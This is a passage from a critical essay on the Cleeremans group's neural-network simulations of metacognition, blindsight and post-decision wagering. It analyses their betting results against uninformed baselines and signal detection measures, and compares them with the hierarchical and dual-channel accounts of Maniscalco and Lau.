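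The first-order network improved steadily from about 10% correct, which is chance level, to 100%. The share of advantageous bets followed a U-shaped curve. Most bets were advantageous early in training, but the share fell to 50% by about epoch 40 and then rose along with the first-order network's accuracy. The low-awareness networks showed a shallower version of the same curve.

Cleeremans and colleagues attribute the second-order network's early success to a safe strategy of mainly betting low while the first-order network got most digits wrong. By epoch 40 the first-order network was right half the time, so betting mainly one way could no longer work. They call this the second-order network's "most doubtful moment" and suggest that it was then searching the first-order network's hidden patterns for a way to separate correct answers from errors. Later it mainly bet high.

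They compare this with how people acquire a skill, where learning may be implicit at first and explicit knowledge may follow. In a third stage, the skill becomes automatic and a person no longer needs metarepresentations to exercise it, but the simulation has no equivalent of this stage. Cleeremans later went further, arguing that around epoch 40 the system as a whole acts on unconscious knowledge, since it recognises digits far more often than chance but bets no better than chance. As training continues, betting and recognition become correlated, which he takes to reflect a shift from unconscious to conscious processing.

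### What a bettor can win without knowing anything about single trials

Suppose the first-order network is right with probability p, and a bettor has no idea which of its answers are right. The bettor bets high with some probability q, which is the same for correct answers and errors. The expected share of advantageous bets (high on correct answers, low on errors) is then

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

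If p is below one half, the term in q is negative, and the bettor does best by never betting high. It then wins 1 − p. If p is above one half, it does best by always betting high, and wins p. The most it can win is therefore

A = max(p, 1 − p)

When p is exactly one half, the term in q vanishes, and the bettor wins half its bets whatever it does.

As p rises from 0.1 to 1, this quantity falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then climbs to 1. A bettor that only keeps track of whether the first-order network is usually right will therefore produce a U-shaped curve. The reported results agree with this baseline wherever they can be compared:

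| Stage of training | First-order network correct | Best uninformed strategy | Baseline for advantageous bets | Reported betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | About 10% | Always low | About 90% | Mostly low bets, mostly advantageous |
| Epoch 40 | 50% | Any | 50% | 50% advantageous |
| After epoch 40 | Rising to 100% | Always high | Equal to the first-order network's accuracy | Mostly high bets, rising with accuracy |

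Changes in p are enough to explain both the fall and the rise in the curve, so neither shows that the second-order network's ability to judge answers changed. They also explain the correlation that Cleeremans describes. After epoch 40, a network that always bets high wins exactly as often as the first-order network is right, so its success at betting correlates perfectly with recognition from one epoch to the next, even though its bets within any one epoch are unrelated to which answers are correct.

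To show knowledge of single trials, the second-order network would have to bet high more often on correct answers than on errors from the same stage of training. In terms of H2 and F2, the shares of correct answers and of errors that receive high bets, the share of advantageous bets is

A = pH2 + (1 − p)(1 − F2)

If the second-order network wins a larger share of its bets than max(p, 1 − p), where p is the first-order network's accuracy, it must be using information about individual trials. For example, when the first-order network is right on 80 answers out of 100, always betting high wins 80 bets. Betting low on half of the 20 errors and high on everything else would win 90.

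Beating the baseline shows that a network has useful information, but a network might have such information and still miss the baseline because it bets high too seldom. Anna and Ben, the two invented bettors, were each right on 75% of their decisions, so always betting high would have made 75% of their bets advantageous. Anna managed 77.5%. Ben managed only 56.5% because he was so cautious, although his type 2 d′ was as good as hers. H2 and F2 are therefore more informative than the total, but Cleeremans and colleagues plot only the total.

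The result at epoch 40 is an exception, because when p is one half the formula reduces to

A = ½ + ½(H2 − F2)

The share of advantageous bets now depends only on how well the bettor can tell correct answers from errors, not on how cautious it is. If the share is 50%, H2 equals F2, and the second-order network could not tell correct answers from errors at all.

Averaging over ten networks doesn't solve the problem. If half of the first-order networks were right 40% of the time and half 60%, their average accuracy would be 50%, but uninformed bettors could win 60% of their bets by always betting low on the weaker networks and high on the stronger ones. An average win rate of 50% is therefore no better than the baseline, and possibly worse.

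This failure is surprising because there is an easy way to do better on the task. There are only ten stimuli, and the paper describes no noise that would make two presentations of the same digit differ. If the first-order network keeps getting a digit right once it has learned it, a bettor could simply remember whether the last answer to each digit was right. It would lose one bet per digit, when the first-order network started to get that digit right, and its performance would not dip. The hidden units that the second-order network reads should be enough to identify the digit, but at epoch 40 the second-order network was evidently not using them this way.

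Even a second-order network that did so would only have learned which digits the first-order network classified reliably. A better test would add noise, so that the first-order network classified some 3s correctly and others incorrectly. If the second-order network then bet more on the correctly classified 3s, learning which digits were usually classified correctly could not explain the difference. It might still have learned to associate the patterns produced by faint or distorted 3s with errors, but this at least resembles what a person does when she distrusts something she only glimpsed.

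Part of Cleeremans's interpretation still holds. At epoch 40, the first-order network recognised digits five times as often as chance, but the bets contained no information about which answers were right. If unconscious knowledge is knowledge that improves performance but not bets, the system had it at that point. But the curve provides no evidence that the system later acquired conscious knowledge. By the end of training, the curve couldn't have provided any, because the first-order network no longer made errors for a bettor to detect.

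### Learning rate as a stand-in for awareness

The difference between the high-awareness and low-awareness networks is harder to interpret because their learning rates differ by a factor of a million. Training for 200 epochs on ten digits gives 2,000 presentations. Under the ordinary backpropagation rule, each presentation can change a weight into a betting unit by at most about 0.15 times the learning rate. At the lower rate of 10⁻⁷, a weight can therefore change by at most about 0.00003 during training, or twice that with a momentum of 0.5.

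A network that learns so little should keep the betting pattern set by its random starting weights. But to produce a U-shaped curve, it must switch from low bets to high ones as the first-order network improves. The two betting units may have started out almost equally active, so that a tiny change in the weights could determine which was more active. Otherwise the network must have learned faster than the stated rate implies. In either case, calling it a system with low awareness of its own states seems to describe what the setting was meant to do, not anything measured in the network.

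According to the radical plasticity thesis, a system is conscious of its states because it has learned about them. If two second-order networks have had the same training, the one with the higher learning rate will usually have learned more, so on this view it should have more of what awareness requires. Cleeremans and colleagues can therefore represent different degrees of awareness by varying the learning rate, without changing the wiring.

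However, a learning rate affects only how a network will change. Two second-order networks with identical weights, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other 10⁻⁷, will make the same bet in the same way when given the same hidden activity. If they differ in awareness, the difference has no effect on how either network currently represents the first-order network. On the radical plasticity thesis, awareness should depend on how much the network has already learned, and a slow learner can catch up with a fast one if it trains for longer.

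A low learning rate also does not resemble blindsight. GY had lived with his blind field for many years and had plenty of time to learn when his guesses were right. The information that guided his guesses seems not to have reached his bets, whereas the low-awareness network receives exactly the same hidden activity as the high-awareness one. A low rate is better suited to modeling a person who is still learning a task, and the Brussels group used it that way in 2010.

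### Betting on cards

Pasquali and colleagues simulated all three of the experiments by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, but only for the Iowa Gambling Task did they use a second-order network that reads the first-order network's hidden units. For blindsight and artificial grammar learning they used a comparator network, which receives the difference between what the first-order network was shown and what it reproduced. They could not use a comparator for the gambling task because the player must choose a deck and bet before seeing the card, so the first-order network's inputs contain no correct answer to compare with its choice.

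The first-order network chooses one of the four decks, which differ in how likely their cards are to win or lose. After each choice, the program shows whether the card has won or lost, and the first-order network's weights change accordingly. The first-order network's hidden units feed a layer of hidden units in the second-order network, which feeds a high-bet unit and a low-bet unit. The second-order network learns to bet high if the card will bring a reward and low if it will bring a penalty. All the weights in both networks change during the game, and the second-order network has had no earlier training in betting.

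In Persaud's experiment, precise questions about the decks improved people's bets but not their choice of decks. Pasquali and colleagues reasoned that the questions must have affected only second-order processing. They trained two sets of 15 networks that differed only in the second-order network's learning rate, and called the low rate "Low Consciousness" and the high rate "High Consciousness".

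With the low rate, the networks learned to choose good decks well before they learned to bet well. With the high rate, they learned to bet well soon after they learned to choose well. The low-rate curves resemble those of Persaud's players who were not asked the questions, and the high-rate curves resemble those of the players who were. Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the higher rate made the second-order network better at using the first-order network's hidden units.

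Part of this result was guaranteed, because no connection leads from the second-order network back to the first-order network. Changing the second-order learning rate therefore could not have affected the choice of decks. By contrast, the finding that questions did not affect people's choices was informative, because the questions might well have done so.

The delay in betting is also easy to produce without any knowledge of individual cards or decks. Consider a bettor that keeps a single number, m, as its estimate of how often cards win. After every card it updates the estimate:

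m ← m + η(w − m)

Here w is 1 if the card won and 0 if it lost, and η is the learning rate. The bettor bets high once m is above one half. Suppose that m starts at 0 and that the player has already learned to choose decks on which 80% of cards win. After n cards the estimate will on average be

0.8 × (1 − (1 − η)ⁿ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 it passes one half after 10 cards, and with a rate of 0.01 after 98. A rate of 0.033 gives a delay of 30 cards, about the shortest typical of Persaud's players. The experimenter can get almost any delay by choosing the learning rate, and a bettor that tracks only how often it has been winning can match the pattern in both conditions. The resemblance between the networks and the players is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

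A higher learning rate might still be a reasonable model of what the questions did. If a question about deck 1 makes a player go over the cards she has drawn from it, she may learn from each card several times. For small changes in the weights, learning from the same card three times has nearly the same effect as tripling the learning rate. But the questions could instead have led players to calculate something they had not calculated before, or to realise that their estimates were good enough to bet on. The simulation can't distinguish these explanations because it represents all of them as a higher learning rate.

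### Predicting a win and representing accuracy

Pasquali and colleagues deny that the networks with the high learning rate represent what they know, though the names of the two conditions might suggest it. They hold that conscious knowledge must be attitude-explicit, a term from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner. Knowledge is attitude-explicit when a system represents that it knows, believes or guesses something, as well as representing the thing itself. In Pasquali and colleagues' models, the second-order network would have to represent how accurate the first-order network's knowledge is, and they say that the hidden-unit reader in the card game does not do this.

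They argue that the second-order network's knowledge depends on the same causal chain as the first-order network's. The hidden activity that leads to the choice of a deck also leads to the bet, and both networks learn which cards pay. So even when the second-order network bets well, its knowledge may remain in the system without being knowledge for the system.

In an earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009) argued that whether wagering is an objective or a subjective measure depends on what produces the bets. In the card game, trial and error can improve bets without awareness, so wagering there is an objective measure of what the network knows, like the choice of decks. The simulation therefore reproduces a difference that Persaud attributed to awareness, using a mechanism that its designers say need not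 involve awareness.

The argument from causal dependence also conflicts with what the group had written in 2007. Cleeremans and colleagues described the second-order networks in both digit models, which also read hidden units, as "wholly independent from the causal chain" of the first-order network. By 2010, Pasquali and colleagues regarded a network wired this way as embedded in the chain. The meaning of independence had changed. A hidden-unit reader is independent in the sense that the first-order network would give the same answer without it, but it bases its bets on the same information that produces the answer.

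By the 2010 standard, then, the digit-betting network does not represent accuracy either. So there is no basis for treating its improvement after epoch 40 as the arrival of conscious knowledge, even if someone showed that its bets beat the baseline.

Using the same information doesn't obviously prevent a system from representing accuracy, though. A doctor can look at the X-ray a colleague used to make a diagnosis and judge that the colleague was wrong. She uses the same evidence, but her judgement is about the diagnosis. The more serious problem with the card-game network is that its bets are right or wrong according to whether the card wins. It can therefore bet well by predicting cards, without representing that there is another network whose choice might be good or bad.

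This can happen even if the bets show type 2 sensitivity. Suppose a player draws half her cards from a deck on which 80% win and half from a deck on which 40% win, so 60% of her cards win overall. If she bets high on the better deck and low on the other, 70% of her bets are advantageous, which is above the baseline. She bets high on 67% of winning cards and 25% of losing ones. To bet this way, she needs to know a fact about the decks, namely which one is better.

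The digit-betting network has a more suitable target, since it bets on whether the first-order network's answer is correct. If it did well on noisy digits, it would have learned something about the first-order network's reliability. However, Cleeremans and colleagues said that the metarepresentations in their simulations had a more limited role than those in people. They proposed that metarepresentations in people indicate whether a person knows, hopes, fears or regrets something, while those in the simulations relate the first-order network's internal states to its inputs and outputs.

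Pasquali and colleagues suggest that hidden-unit readers may nonetheless be an early stage in learning to judge one's own knowledge. A child might first learn to bet or to feel sure in each task separately, by repeatedly finding out whether she was right. After many tasks, what she had learned might no longer depend on any one task and might let her assess a new judgement immediately, as a comparator does. They did not simulate this transition. In their other two models, they built in the comparator from the start, with fixed connections.

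## Networks that compare input with output

Pasquali and colleagues modeled blindsight and artificial grammar learning with a comparator network in place of the network that reads the first-order network's hidden units. The comparator network wagers according to the difference between the first-order network's input and its output.

### From stimulus to bet

In both models the first-order network is an autoassociator, meaning it learns to reproduce its own input. It has as many output units as input units, with a layer of hidden units in between. The input is also the desired output, so the network doesn't need the separate teacher that worried Hinton.

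Every output unit has some activity between 0 and 1, so the network needs a rule to turn its reproduction of the input into a decision. Pasquali and colleagues use a winner-take-all rule, which picks the most active unit. This avoids having to choose how closely the whole output must match the input for a stimulus to be accepted. In the blindsight model, the rule picks one output unit. In the grammar model, the output units form columns, one for each position in a letter string, and the rule picks a letter in each column. The same rule chooses between the two betting units.

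The comparator has one unit for each pair of matching input and output units, and fixed connections set its activity to the difference between them. Juan David Vargas Mazuera rebuilt the model in current software for a master's thesis. Vargas Mazuera (2025), in *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*, writes the comparison as

C = X − Y

Here X is the list of input activities and Y the list of output activities. A positive difference means that the first-order network left out something in the input, and a negative one means that it added something. The connections that compute these differences are fixed, and Pasquali and colleagues call this step "innate" in their 2009 version. Training changes only the weights from the comparator units to the two betting units. Each betting unit multiplies every difference by a weight and sums the products.

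Here is an invented example with three possible stimulus positions. The stimulus is at position 2 on both trials.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A: input | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Trial A: output | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Trial A: difference | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Trial B: input | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Trial B: output | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Trial B: difference | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

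On trial A, the output unit for position 2 wins, which is correct, and the differences are small. On trial B, the unit for position 1 wins, which is wrong, and two of the differences are large. A second-order network that wagers well would bet high on A and low on B. During training, its target is a high bet whenever the first-order network responds correctly, including when it correctly rejects a pattern with no stimulus, and a low bet otherwise.

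Apart from their sign, these differences are the quantities y − d that backpropagation starts from when it adjusts an autoassociator's weights. Ordinarily, only the learning procedure has access to them. The comparator turns them into a pattern of activity that a second network can take as input. Pasquali and colleagues cite earlier proposals that the brain uses comparators, particularly to give a person the sense that she is the agent of her own actions.

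However, a weighted sum is a poor way to read the pattern. With equal weights, the differences on trial B add up to −0.02, which is closer to zero than the 0.04 on trial A, because the missing activity at position 2 nearly cancels the extra activity at position 1. Unequal weights would solve the problem for this trial, but not in general. Suppose the bettor bets low on some pattern of differences and also on the same pattern with every sign reversed. The average of the two patterns is zero everywhere. A bettor that only compares weighted sums must also bet low on the average of any two patterns it bets low on, so it will bet low when the output matches the input perfectly.

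This kind of wagering network therefore can't fully learn the rule "bet high on a match and low on a mismatch". It can learn to bet low on errors in some directions but not in the opposite ones. Squaring the differences first would remove this limit, and adding another layer of hidden units between the comparator and the wagering units could too. The limit matters less if most errors go in the same direction, for example if the first-order network often misses stimuli but rarely reports ones that are absent.

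### What independence amounts to

Pasquali and colleagues place the comparator outside the first-order network's causal chain, which runs from the input units through the hidden units to the output units. The differences between input and output play no part in that chain and can be computed only after the first-order network has produced its output. According to Timmermans and colleagues, the first-order network uses one kind of information to do its task and the second-order network uses another to bet. Pasquali and colleagues think a system needs this kind of access to represent how accurate its knowledge is, as attitude-explicit knowledge requires.

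They also want to prevent the second-order network from memorising which stimuli call for a high bet. Their two safeguards are that the comparison forms automatically, without feedback, and that the second-order network learns to use it in an earlier phase of training. The second safeguard is fully in place only in the grammar model, because in the blindsight model the second-order network learns to bet on the same patterns it is later tested on.

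Causal independence doesn't give the bettor any information that the first-order network's input lacks. Once that network's weights are fixed, its input determines its output (leaving aside any random element), and therefore the difference between the two. The comparator changes the form of the information. Its subtraction makes a fact about the first-order network's performance available to a very simple second-order network. This is a fair example of representational redescription, even though the modellers did the redescribing.

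The comparator network also improves on the card-game network, which could bet well by predicting cards. The difference between the first-order network's input and output is a relation between two of that network's states. The comparator network is the strongest candidate for representing accuracy, if any of these small networks does.

But the comparator measures accuracy against the input, not against the world. If noise made an empty position brighter than the position of the stimulus, an autoassociator that copied the input perfectly would choose the wrong position. Every difference between input and output would be zero, so the bettor would have no sign of the error. This matters because Pasquali and colleagues simulated blindsight with noise in the input.

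### Blindsight as added noise

They trained 15 networks to discriminate among arbitrary stimulus positions and to bet on their own responses at the same time. They then tested the networks on the training patterns, which stood for the strong (suprathreshold) stimuli that GY was aware of, and on noisier versions of those patterns, which stood for the weak (subthreshold) ones. Since GY's blindsight comes from brain damage, they could have cut connections between the two networks instead. They decided against this because it would have guaranteed poor betting. The decision was sensible because it allowed for the possibility that the simulation would fail.

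Two later rebuilds give an idea of the scale, although their settings may differ from those of 2010. Vargas Mazuera's first-order network has 100 input units, 60 hidden units and 100 output units. Half of the patterns contain only activity below 0.02, and in the other half one unit has an activity somewhere between 0 and 1. Fleming, Dumas and colleagues, in *Tutorial 1*, a lesson for the online school Neuromatch Academy, use no noise for the suprathreshold patterns. For the subthreshold patterns they give each unit a random activity of up to 0.02 plus a constant 0.0012. The stimulus itself is no weaker than before. (Both rebuilds have a third condition, "low vision", in which it is.)

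In the lesson, the second-order network also learns a different target, which is a high bet if the input contains a stimulus of at least 0.5 and a low bet otherwise. When the first-order network correctly detects no stimulus, the target is therefore a low bet, whereas in the 2010 model it is a high one. The lesson's second-order network is thus a second stimulus detector and doesn't have to evaluate the first-order network.

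Pasquali and colleagues report that their simulations closely capture the human results. The table gives percentages of all trials, with GY's repeated for comparison:

| | High bet, correct | High bet, wrong | Low bet, correct | Low bet, wrong | Advantageous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, subthreshold | 29 | 2 | 49.5 | 19.5 | 48.5 |
| Networks, suprathreshold | 50.5 | 4.5 | 29.5 | 15.5 | 66 |
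| GY, subthreshold | 12 | 6 | 62 | 20 | 32 |
| GY, suprathreshold | 72 | 2 | 18 | 8 | 80 |

The networks' accuracy rose only from 78.5% with noise to 80% without it, while the share of advantageous bets rose by 17.5 points. This comparison is cleaner in one respect than the human one, because GY was much more accurate with the strong stimuli.

The 78.5% accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. In the Neuromatch lesson, three quarters of the patterns count as having no stimulus. These are all of the noise patterns and the roughly half of the others whose stimulus is below 0.5. If the 2010 patterns were similar, a network that always answered "absent" would have been right about 75% of the time. Timmermans and colleagues did find that type 1 sensitivity rose as the networks trained, so the networks learned to discriminate.

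### Cautious bets and preserved insight

Pasquali and colleagues say that the networks in the noisy condition bet at chance level, because 48.5% is close to 50%. But 50% is the wrong baseline for a bettor that rarely bets high. These networks bet high on 31% of trials. If they had placed the same number of high bets at random, only 39% of their bets would have been advantageous:

0.785 × 0.31 + 0.215 × 0.69 = 0.39

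So the bets did contain information about which responses were correct. Type 2 sensitivity measures how much. In the noisy condition, the networks bet high on 29 of every 78.5 correct responses, so H2 is 0.369, and on 2 of every 21.5 errors, so F2 is 0.093. Then z(H2) is −0.33 and z(F2) is −1.32, which gives

type 2 d′ = −0.33 + 1.32 = 0.99

c = −(−0.33 − 1.32)/2 = 0.83

The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

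| | H2 | F2 | Type 2 d′ | Type 2 criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, subthreshold | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Networks, suprathreshold | 0.63 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| GY, subthreshold | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.86 |
| GY, suprathreshold | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Noise made the networks much less likely to bet high, but their wagers still distinguished correct responses from errors almost as well as before. GY also became more cautious with weak stimuli, but unlike the networks, he lost all ability to tell when he was right.

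Caution accounts for nearly all of the networks' poor betting in the noisy condition, but for less than half of GY's poor betting. If the networks had kept their d′ of 0.99 under noise but had bet as readily as they did without it, about 64% of their bets would have been advantageous, close to the 66% they achieved without noise. If GY had kept his d′ of −0.25 but lost all his caution, his share would have risen from 32% to about 45%, still far below the 80% he achieved with strong stimuli.

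In the noisy condition, the networks were right on 94% of their high bets and 72% of their low ones. The simplest model of a cautious bettor, with two possible answers and normally distributed evidence, predicts about 95% for the high bets, given the networks' accuracy and share of high bets. GY, by contrast, was right less often on his high bets than on his low ones.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because the networks' percentages are averages over 15 networks, and a d′ calculated from averages can differ from the average of each network's d′. GY's negative value also depends on a small share of trials. But neither problem is likely to eliminate the difference between 0.99 and −0.25.

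The way noise reaches the bettor may explain why noise affects its caution but not its sensitivity. With the settings in the Neuromatch lesson, the noise on 100 units adds up to about 1.12 on a typical trial and varies by only about 0.06 between trials. If the first-order network doesn't reproduce the noise and the betting weights are roughly equal, the noise raises the weighted sum of the differences by almost the same amount on every trial. A bettor that has learned to bet low when the output leaves out part of the input will then bet low more often, but its sums will still separate correct responses from errors as well as before. If the 2010 networks worked like this, their caution came from a constant shift that was absent during training. A patient with a damaged visual cortex may have a quite different problem.

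### The 2012 signal detection analysis

In 2012 three of the modellers (Timmermans, Pasquali and Cleeremans) and the psychiatrist Leonhard Schilbach published a signal detection analysis of the comparator networks. They reran the simulations, adding a test after every block of training. When they tested the blindsight networks with noise, they found "a preserved sensitivity but a highly conservative bias". They acknowledged that this differs from the human data, which suggest a loss of sensitivity.

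Their defence is that the human data may be misleading. They cite studies by Morten Overgaard and colleagues in which the patient showed a lack of sensitivity with only two response options, but not with a scale of several steps. On the graded scale, the patient's problem was a very cautious criterion, as in the model. Researchers dispute whether blindsight is faint vision that patients are reluctant to report, but the defence has difficulties even if it is.

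The networks also have only two options, a high bet and a low bet. If two-option measures hide the sensitivity of a system that is just cautious, they should have hidden the networks' sensitivity too, but the networks' type 2 d′ was still about 1. GY used the same two options for strong stimuli, and his d′ there was 1.68. Perhaps a choice between two bets is misleading only for faint and unfamiliar experiences, but then the model is missing whatever causes this.

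The defence also changes what the model is meant to explain. In 2010 Pasquali and colleagues presented it as an account of GY's bets, which Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had reported in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007). If those bets give a false picture of blindsight, reproducing them is no achievement, and the networks reproduce only GY's caution. To test the new interpretation fairly, Timmermans and colleagues would need to give the second-order network a graded response and compare it with patients' graded reports, which they don't do.

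During training, the networks needed about 30 of the 150 blocks to learn to detect anything. At about that point, their type 2 sensitivity was highest and their type 2 criterion was most liberal, meaning that their threshold for betting high was lowest. Sensitivity then fell to a moderate level and the bets became more cautious. Timmermans and colleagues say that subjective performance makes up for a lack of objective knowledge during training. They call the model a hybrid partly because its betting performance can exceed its first-order performance.

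A simpler explanation is that early errors are easy to detect. An untrained first-order network might answer "absent" on every trial. It would be right on every blank pattern and wrong on every stimulus, so its type 1 sensitivity would be zero. But the comparator also receives the input. On every stimulus trial, one difference would be large and positive, and a bettor could learn to bet low on exactly those trials. The bettor's type 2 sensitivity would be nearly perfect because it had detected the stimulus that the first-order network missed.

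The bets of this imagined network contain information that its answers lack, which is the reverse of GY's blindsight. A person who could tell that she had just missed a light would normally change her answer. The networks can't, because no connection leads from the second-order network back to the first. Timmermans and colleagues name this as one of the model's two main limitations. The other is that every response takes a single step, so neither the decision nor the bet can develop over time.

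### Betting on letter strings

People can bet on a kind of question they have never bet on before, without first finding out how often they get it right. In the more ambitious grammar simulation, Pasquali and colleagues wanted a second-order network that could do the same.

They first trained both networks on random patterns. The first-order network learned on only half of these patterns, so the second-order network was trained on both good and bad reproductions. The second-order network had to bet high when the first-order network's output matched its input and low when it didn't. Then they reset the first-order network's weights to their starting values and froze the second-order network's weights for the rest of the simulation.

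Next, the first-order network learned to reproduce strings from an artificial grammar. Pasquali and colleagues trained one set of 15 networks for three blocks to represent the implicit condition, in which people didn't know the rules, and another set of 15 for twelve blocks to represent the explicit condition, in which they did. The test used new strings. In Vargas Mazuera's rebuild, the strings have three to eight letters, and the first-order network has 48 input units, enough for six possible letters in each of eight positions.

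The second-order network never received feedback on a bet about a letter string, so it couldn't have learned which strings to bet high on. This is the best feature of the comparator models because it avoids an objection to the digit-betting network, which could have learned which digits the first-order network usually got right.

The results are again percentages of all trials, and the d′ and c columns are calculated from them.

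| | High bet, correct | High bet, wrong | Low bet, correct | Low bet, wrong | Type 2 d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, implicit | 36 | 6.5 | 44.5 | 13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| People, explicit | 53.2 | 7.3 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Networks, short training | 36.5 | 8.5 | 35.5 | 19.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Networks, long training | 63.5 | 0.5 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.15 |

Here the networks' type 2 sensitivity roughly doubles with longer training. The value for the long-trained networks is imprecise, though, because they made errors on only 2% of trials. The table rounds to the nearest half a percent, so they could have bet high on anywhere from about 12% to 38% of those errors, which puts d′ between 0.7 and 1.5.

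A more serious problem is that the networks' accuracy rose from 72% to 98%. Persaud and his co-authors prevented such a rise in the human experiment by showing the strings more briefly, so people bet better without judging better. The simulation doesn't reproduce that result. Better type 1 performance tends to raise type 2 d′ by itself, so the rise in the networks' type 2 d′ needs no special explanation.

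Pasquali and colleagues knew about this difference. In the 2009 version, they left the human figures for the explicit condition blank in the table and said the networks should not be compared with the human results there, since they had not simulated the shorter exposure. In 2010 they again said they had not simulated it, but they filled in the human figures and called the results a good fit. They could have tried for a closer match by adding noise to the strings after long training until accuracy fell back to 72%. They had already used noise this way for blindsight. If type 2 d′ had stayed high, the simulation would have reproduced what Persaud and his co-authors found.

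Because the second-order network's weights are frozen, it responds to a given pattern of differences in the same way after short and long training, so any change in its bets must come from the first-order network. Timmermans and colleagues confirmed this when they tracked the grammar networks over all twelve blocks. Type 2 sensitivity rose along with type 1 sensitivity, though not as much. They describe the second-order network as a simple observer of the first-order network's knowledge.

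The simulation models the difference between implicit and explicit knowledge by giving the first-order network more practice, which is odd for a group that explains consciousness by metarepresentation. Telling people the rules presumably changed how they could think about their judgements. The blindsight simulation also uses the same second-order network in both conditions and changes only the input. Of the three simulations, only the card game varies the second-order network itself, by changing its learning rate, and Pasquali and colleagues deny that the network in that simulation represents its own accuracy.

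### Losing to a bettor that always bets high

Betting high every time wins as often as the first-order network is right. None of the comparator networks did as well as this:

| | Advantageous bets | If every bet were high |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, blindsight, subthreshold | 48.5% | 78.5% |
| Networks, blindsight, suprathreshold | 66% | 80% |
| Networks, grammar, short training | 56% | 72% |
| Networks, grammar, long training | 65% | 98% |

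The result is similar when the wagers are counted in money. Persaud reports that GY bet either 1 or 2, winning his stake if he was right and losing it if he was wrong. With these stakes, the networks in the suprathreshold condition would win 106 in 100 trials, compared with 120 if they bet high every time. The grammar networks with long training would win 159, compared with 192 if they always bet high.

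People also did worse than this simple rule. GY would have won 160 instead of 150 on the strong stimuli by always betting high. Falling short of the rule doesn't count against the networks as models of people, but it does undermine the claim that advantageous betting above 50% shows that the networks know when they are right. The long-trained grammar networks bet high on 64% of trials. Because they were nearly always right, 63% of all their bets would have been advantageous even if they had placed the high bets at random, and they achieved 65%. After short training, random placement would have given 48% and the networks achieved 56%, so how they placed their bets made more difference in the condition that was supposed to show less awareness.

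The networks may bet low because of the phase in which they learned to bet. Dislike of losing money, which may explain people's low bets, can't explain theirs. The blindsight networks learned to bet while the first-order network was still making mistakes early in its training. The grammar networks learned on random patterns, half of which were presented without first-order learning. Low bets were often right in both cases, and a second-order network that stops learning at that point may keep betting low after the first-order network has become reliable. The digit-betting network, whose weights kept changing, switched to mostly high bets once those became the better choice.

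The grammar task may provide a further reason, depending on how the first-order network rejects a string. Suppose it accepts a string when its winning letters match the input and rejects it when they don't. Every ungrammatical string it correctly rejects then produces a mismatch. The second-order network has learned to bet low on mismatches, so it will tend to bet low on these correct rejections, even though a high bet would be better. This fits the result that, after long training, 34.5 of every 36 low bets were on correct decisions. The published table combines grammatical and ungrammatical strings, so it doesn't show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the second-order network was often betting on whether a string looked familiar rather than on whether the first-order network had judged it correctly.

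## Whether betting needs a separate network

A system can bet on its own answers without a second network. Colin Clifford and colleagues, for example, mimicked GY's behaviour with a signal detection model that uses the same evidence for the answer and the bet. If people bet this way, the brain may not have the second-order network that Cleeremans and his colleagues built into their models.

### Three routes from stimulus to bet

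*The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2016) compares the single-signal account with two others. In a hierarchy, the bet comes from a later stage, where the evidence may have become weaker or noisier. With two channels, the decision and the bet rely mainly on separate streams of evidence, each with its own noise. The table shows these routes next to those in the Brussels networks.

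| | Route to the decision | Route to the bet |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | stimulus → evidence → decision | stimulus → evidence → bet |
| Hierarchy | stimulus → evidence → decision | stimulus → evidence → degraded copy → bet |
| Two channels | stimulus → evidence 1 → decision | stimulus → evidence 2 → bet |
| Hidden-unit reader | input → hidden units → output | input → hidden units → second-order units → bet |
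| Comparator network | input → hidden units → output | input and output → differences → bet |

Suppose positive evidence means "square", negative evidence means "diamond", and a high bet requires evidence of more than 1 in either direction. If the evidence is 1.5, a single-signal system answers "square" and bets high. A hierarchy whose later stage receives only 60% of the evidence gives the same answer but bets low, because only 0.9 gets through. In a two-channel system, the second channel, which sets the bet, might hold −0.2 on the same trial. The system would answer "square" and bet low, however strong the evidence in the first channel was.

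The hidden-unit reader receives the first-order network's hidden activity at full strength and with no added noise. In terms of information, this makes it closer to the single-signal account, with many numbers in place of one. Timmermans and colleagues nevertheless call it strictly hierarchical, and Maniscalco and Lau cite the group's 2007 paper as a hierarchical proposal.

The comparator network is harder to classify. Timmermans and colleagues say it is in principle a dual-channel model, because the answer and the bet use different information. But both networks depend on how the first-order network performs, as in a hierarchy, so they call the comparator a hybrid. It isn't a dual-channel model in Maniscalco and Lau's sense, since it has no second source of noise. The comparator also receives the original input, so the bet can use information that the first-order network may have lost on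 the way to its answer. In Maniscalco and Lau's hierarchical models, by contrast, the later stage never has more information than the decision had.

### Masked squares and diamonds

Maniscalco and Lau tested which account fits people best by showing 59 students a ring of eight identical shapes, either squares or diamonds, for 33 milliseconds. A mask tracing the shapes' outlines followed after one of eight delays, from 0 to 117 milliseconds. Each student did 800 trials, naming the shape and then rating on a four-point scale how clearly they had seen it.

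Accuracy dropped at medium delays and recovered at long ones. Visibility followed a similar curve, except that at 17 milliseconds students named the shape about as accurately as at the two longest delays but said they saw it much less clearly. Any model has to explain how visibility can differ at similar levels of accuracy.

Maniscalco and Lau left out 20 students, most of whom had scored below chance at some delay, and concentrated on the 20 of the remaining 39 who showed the exception most strongly. They fitted 26 models to each student's responses and gave each model an Akaike weight, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The weights of all the models add up to 1. Adding up the published averages for each class gives:

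| | Models tested | Total weight | Weight per model |
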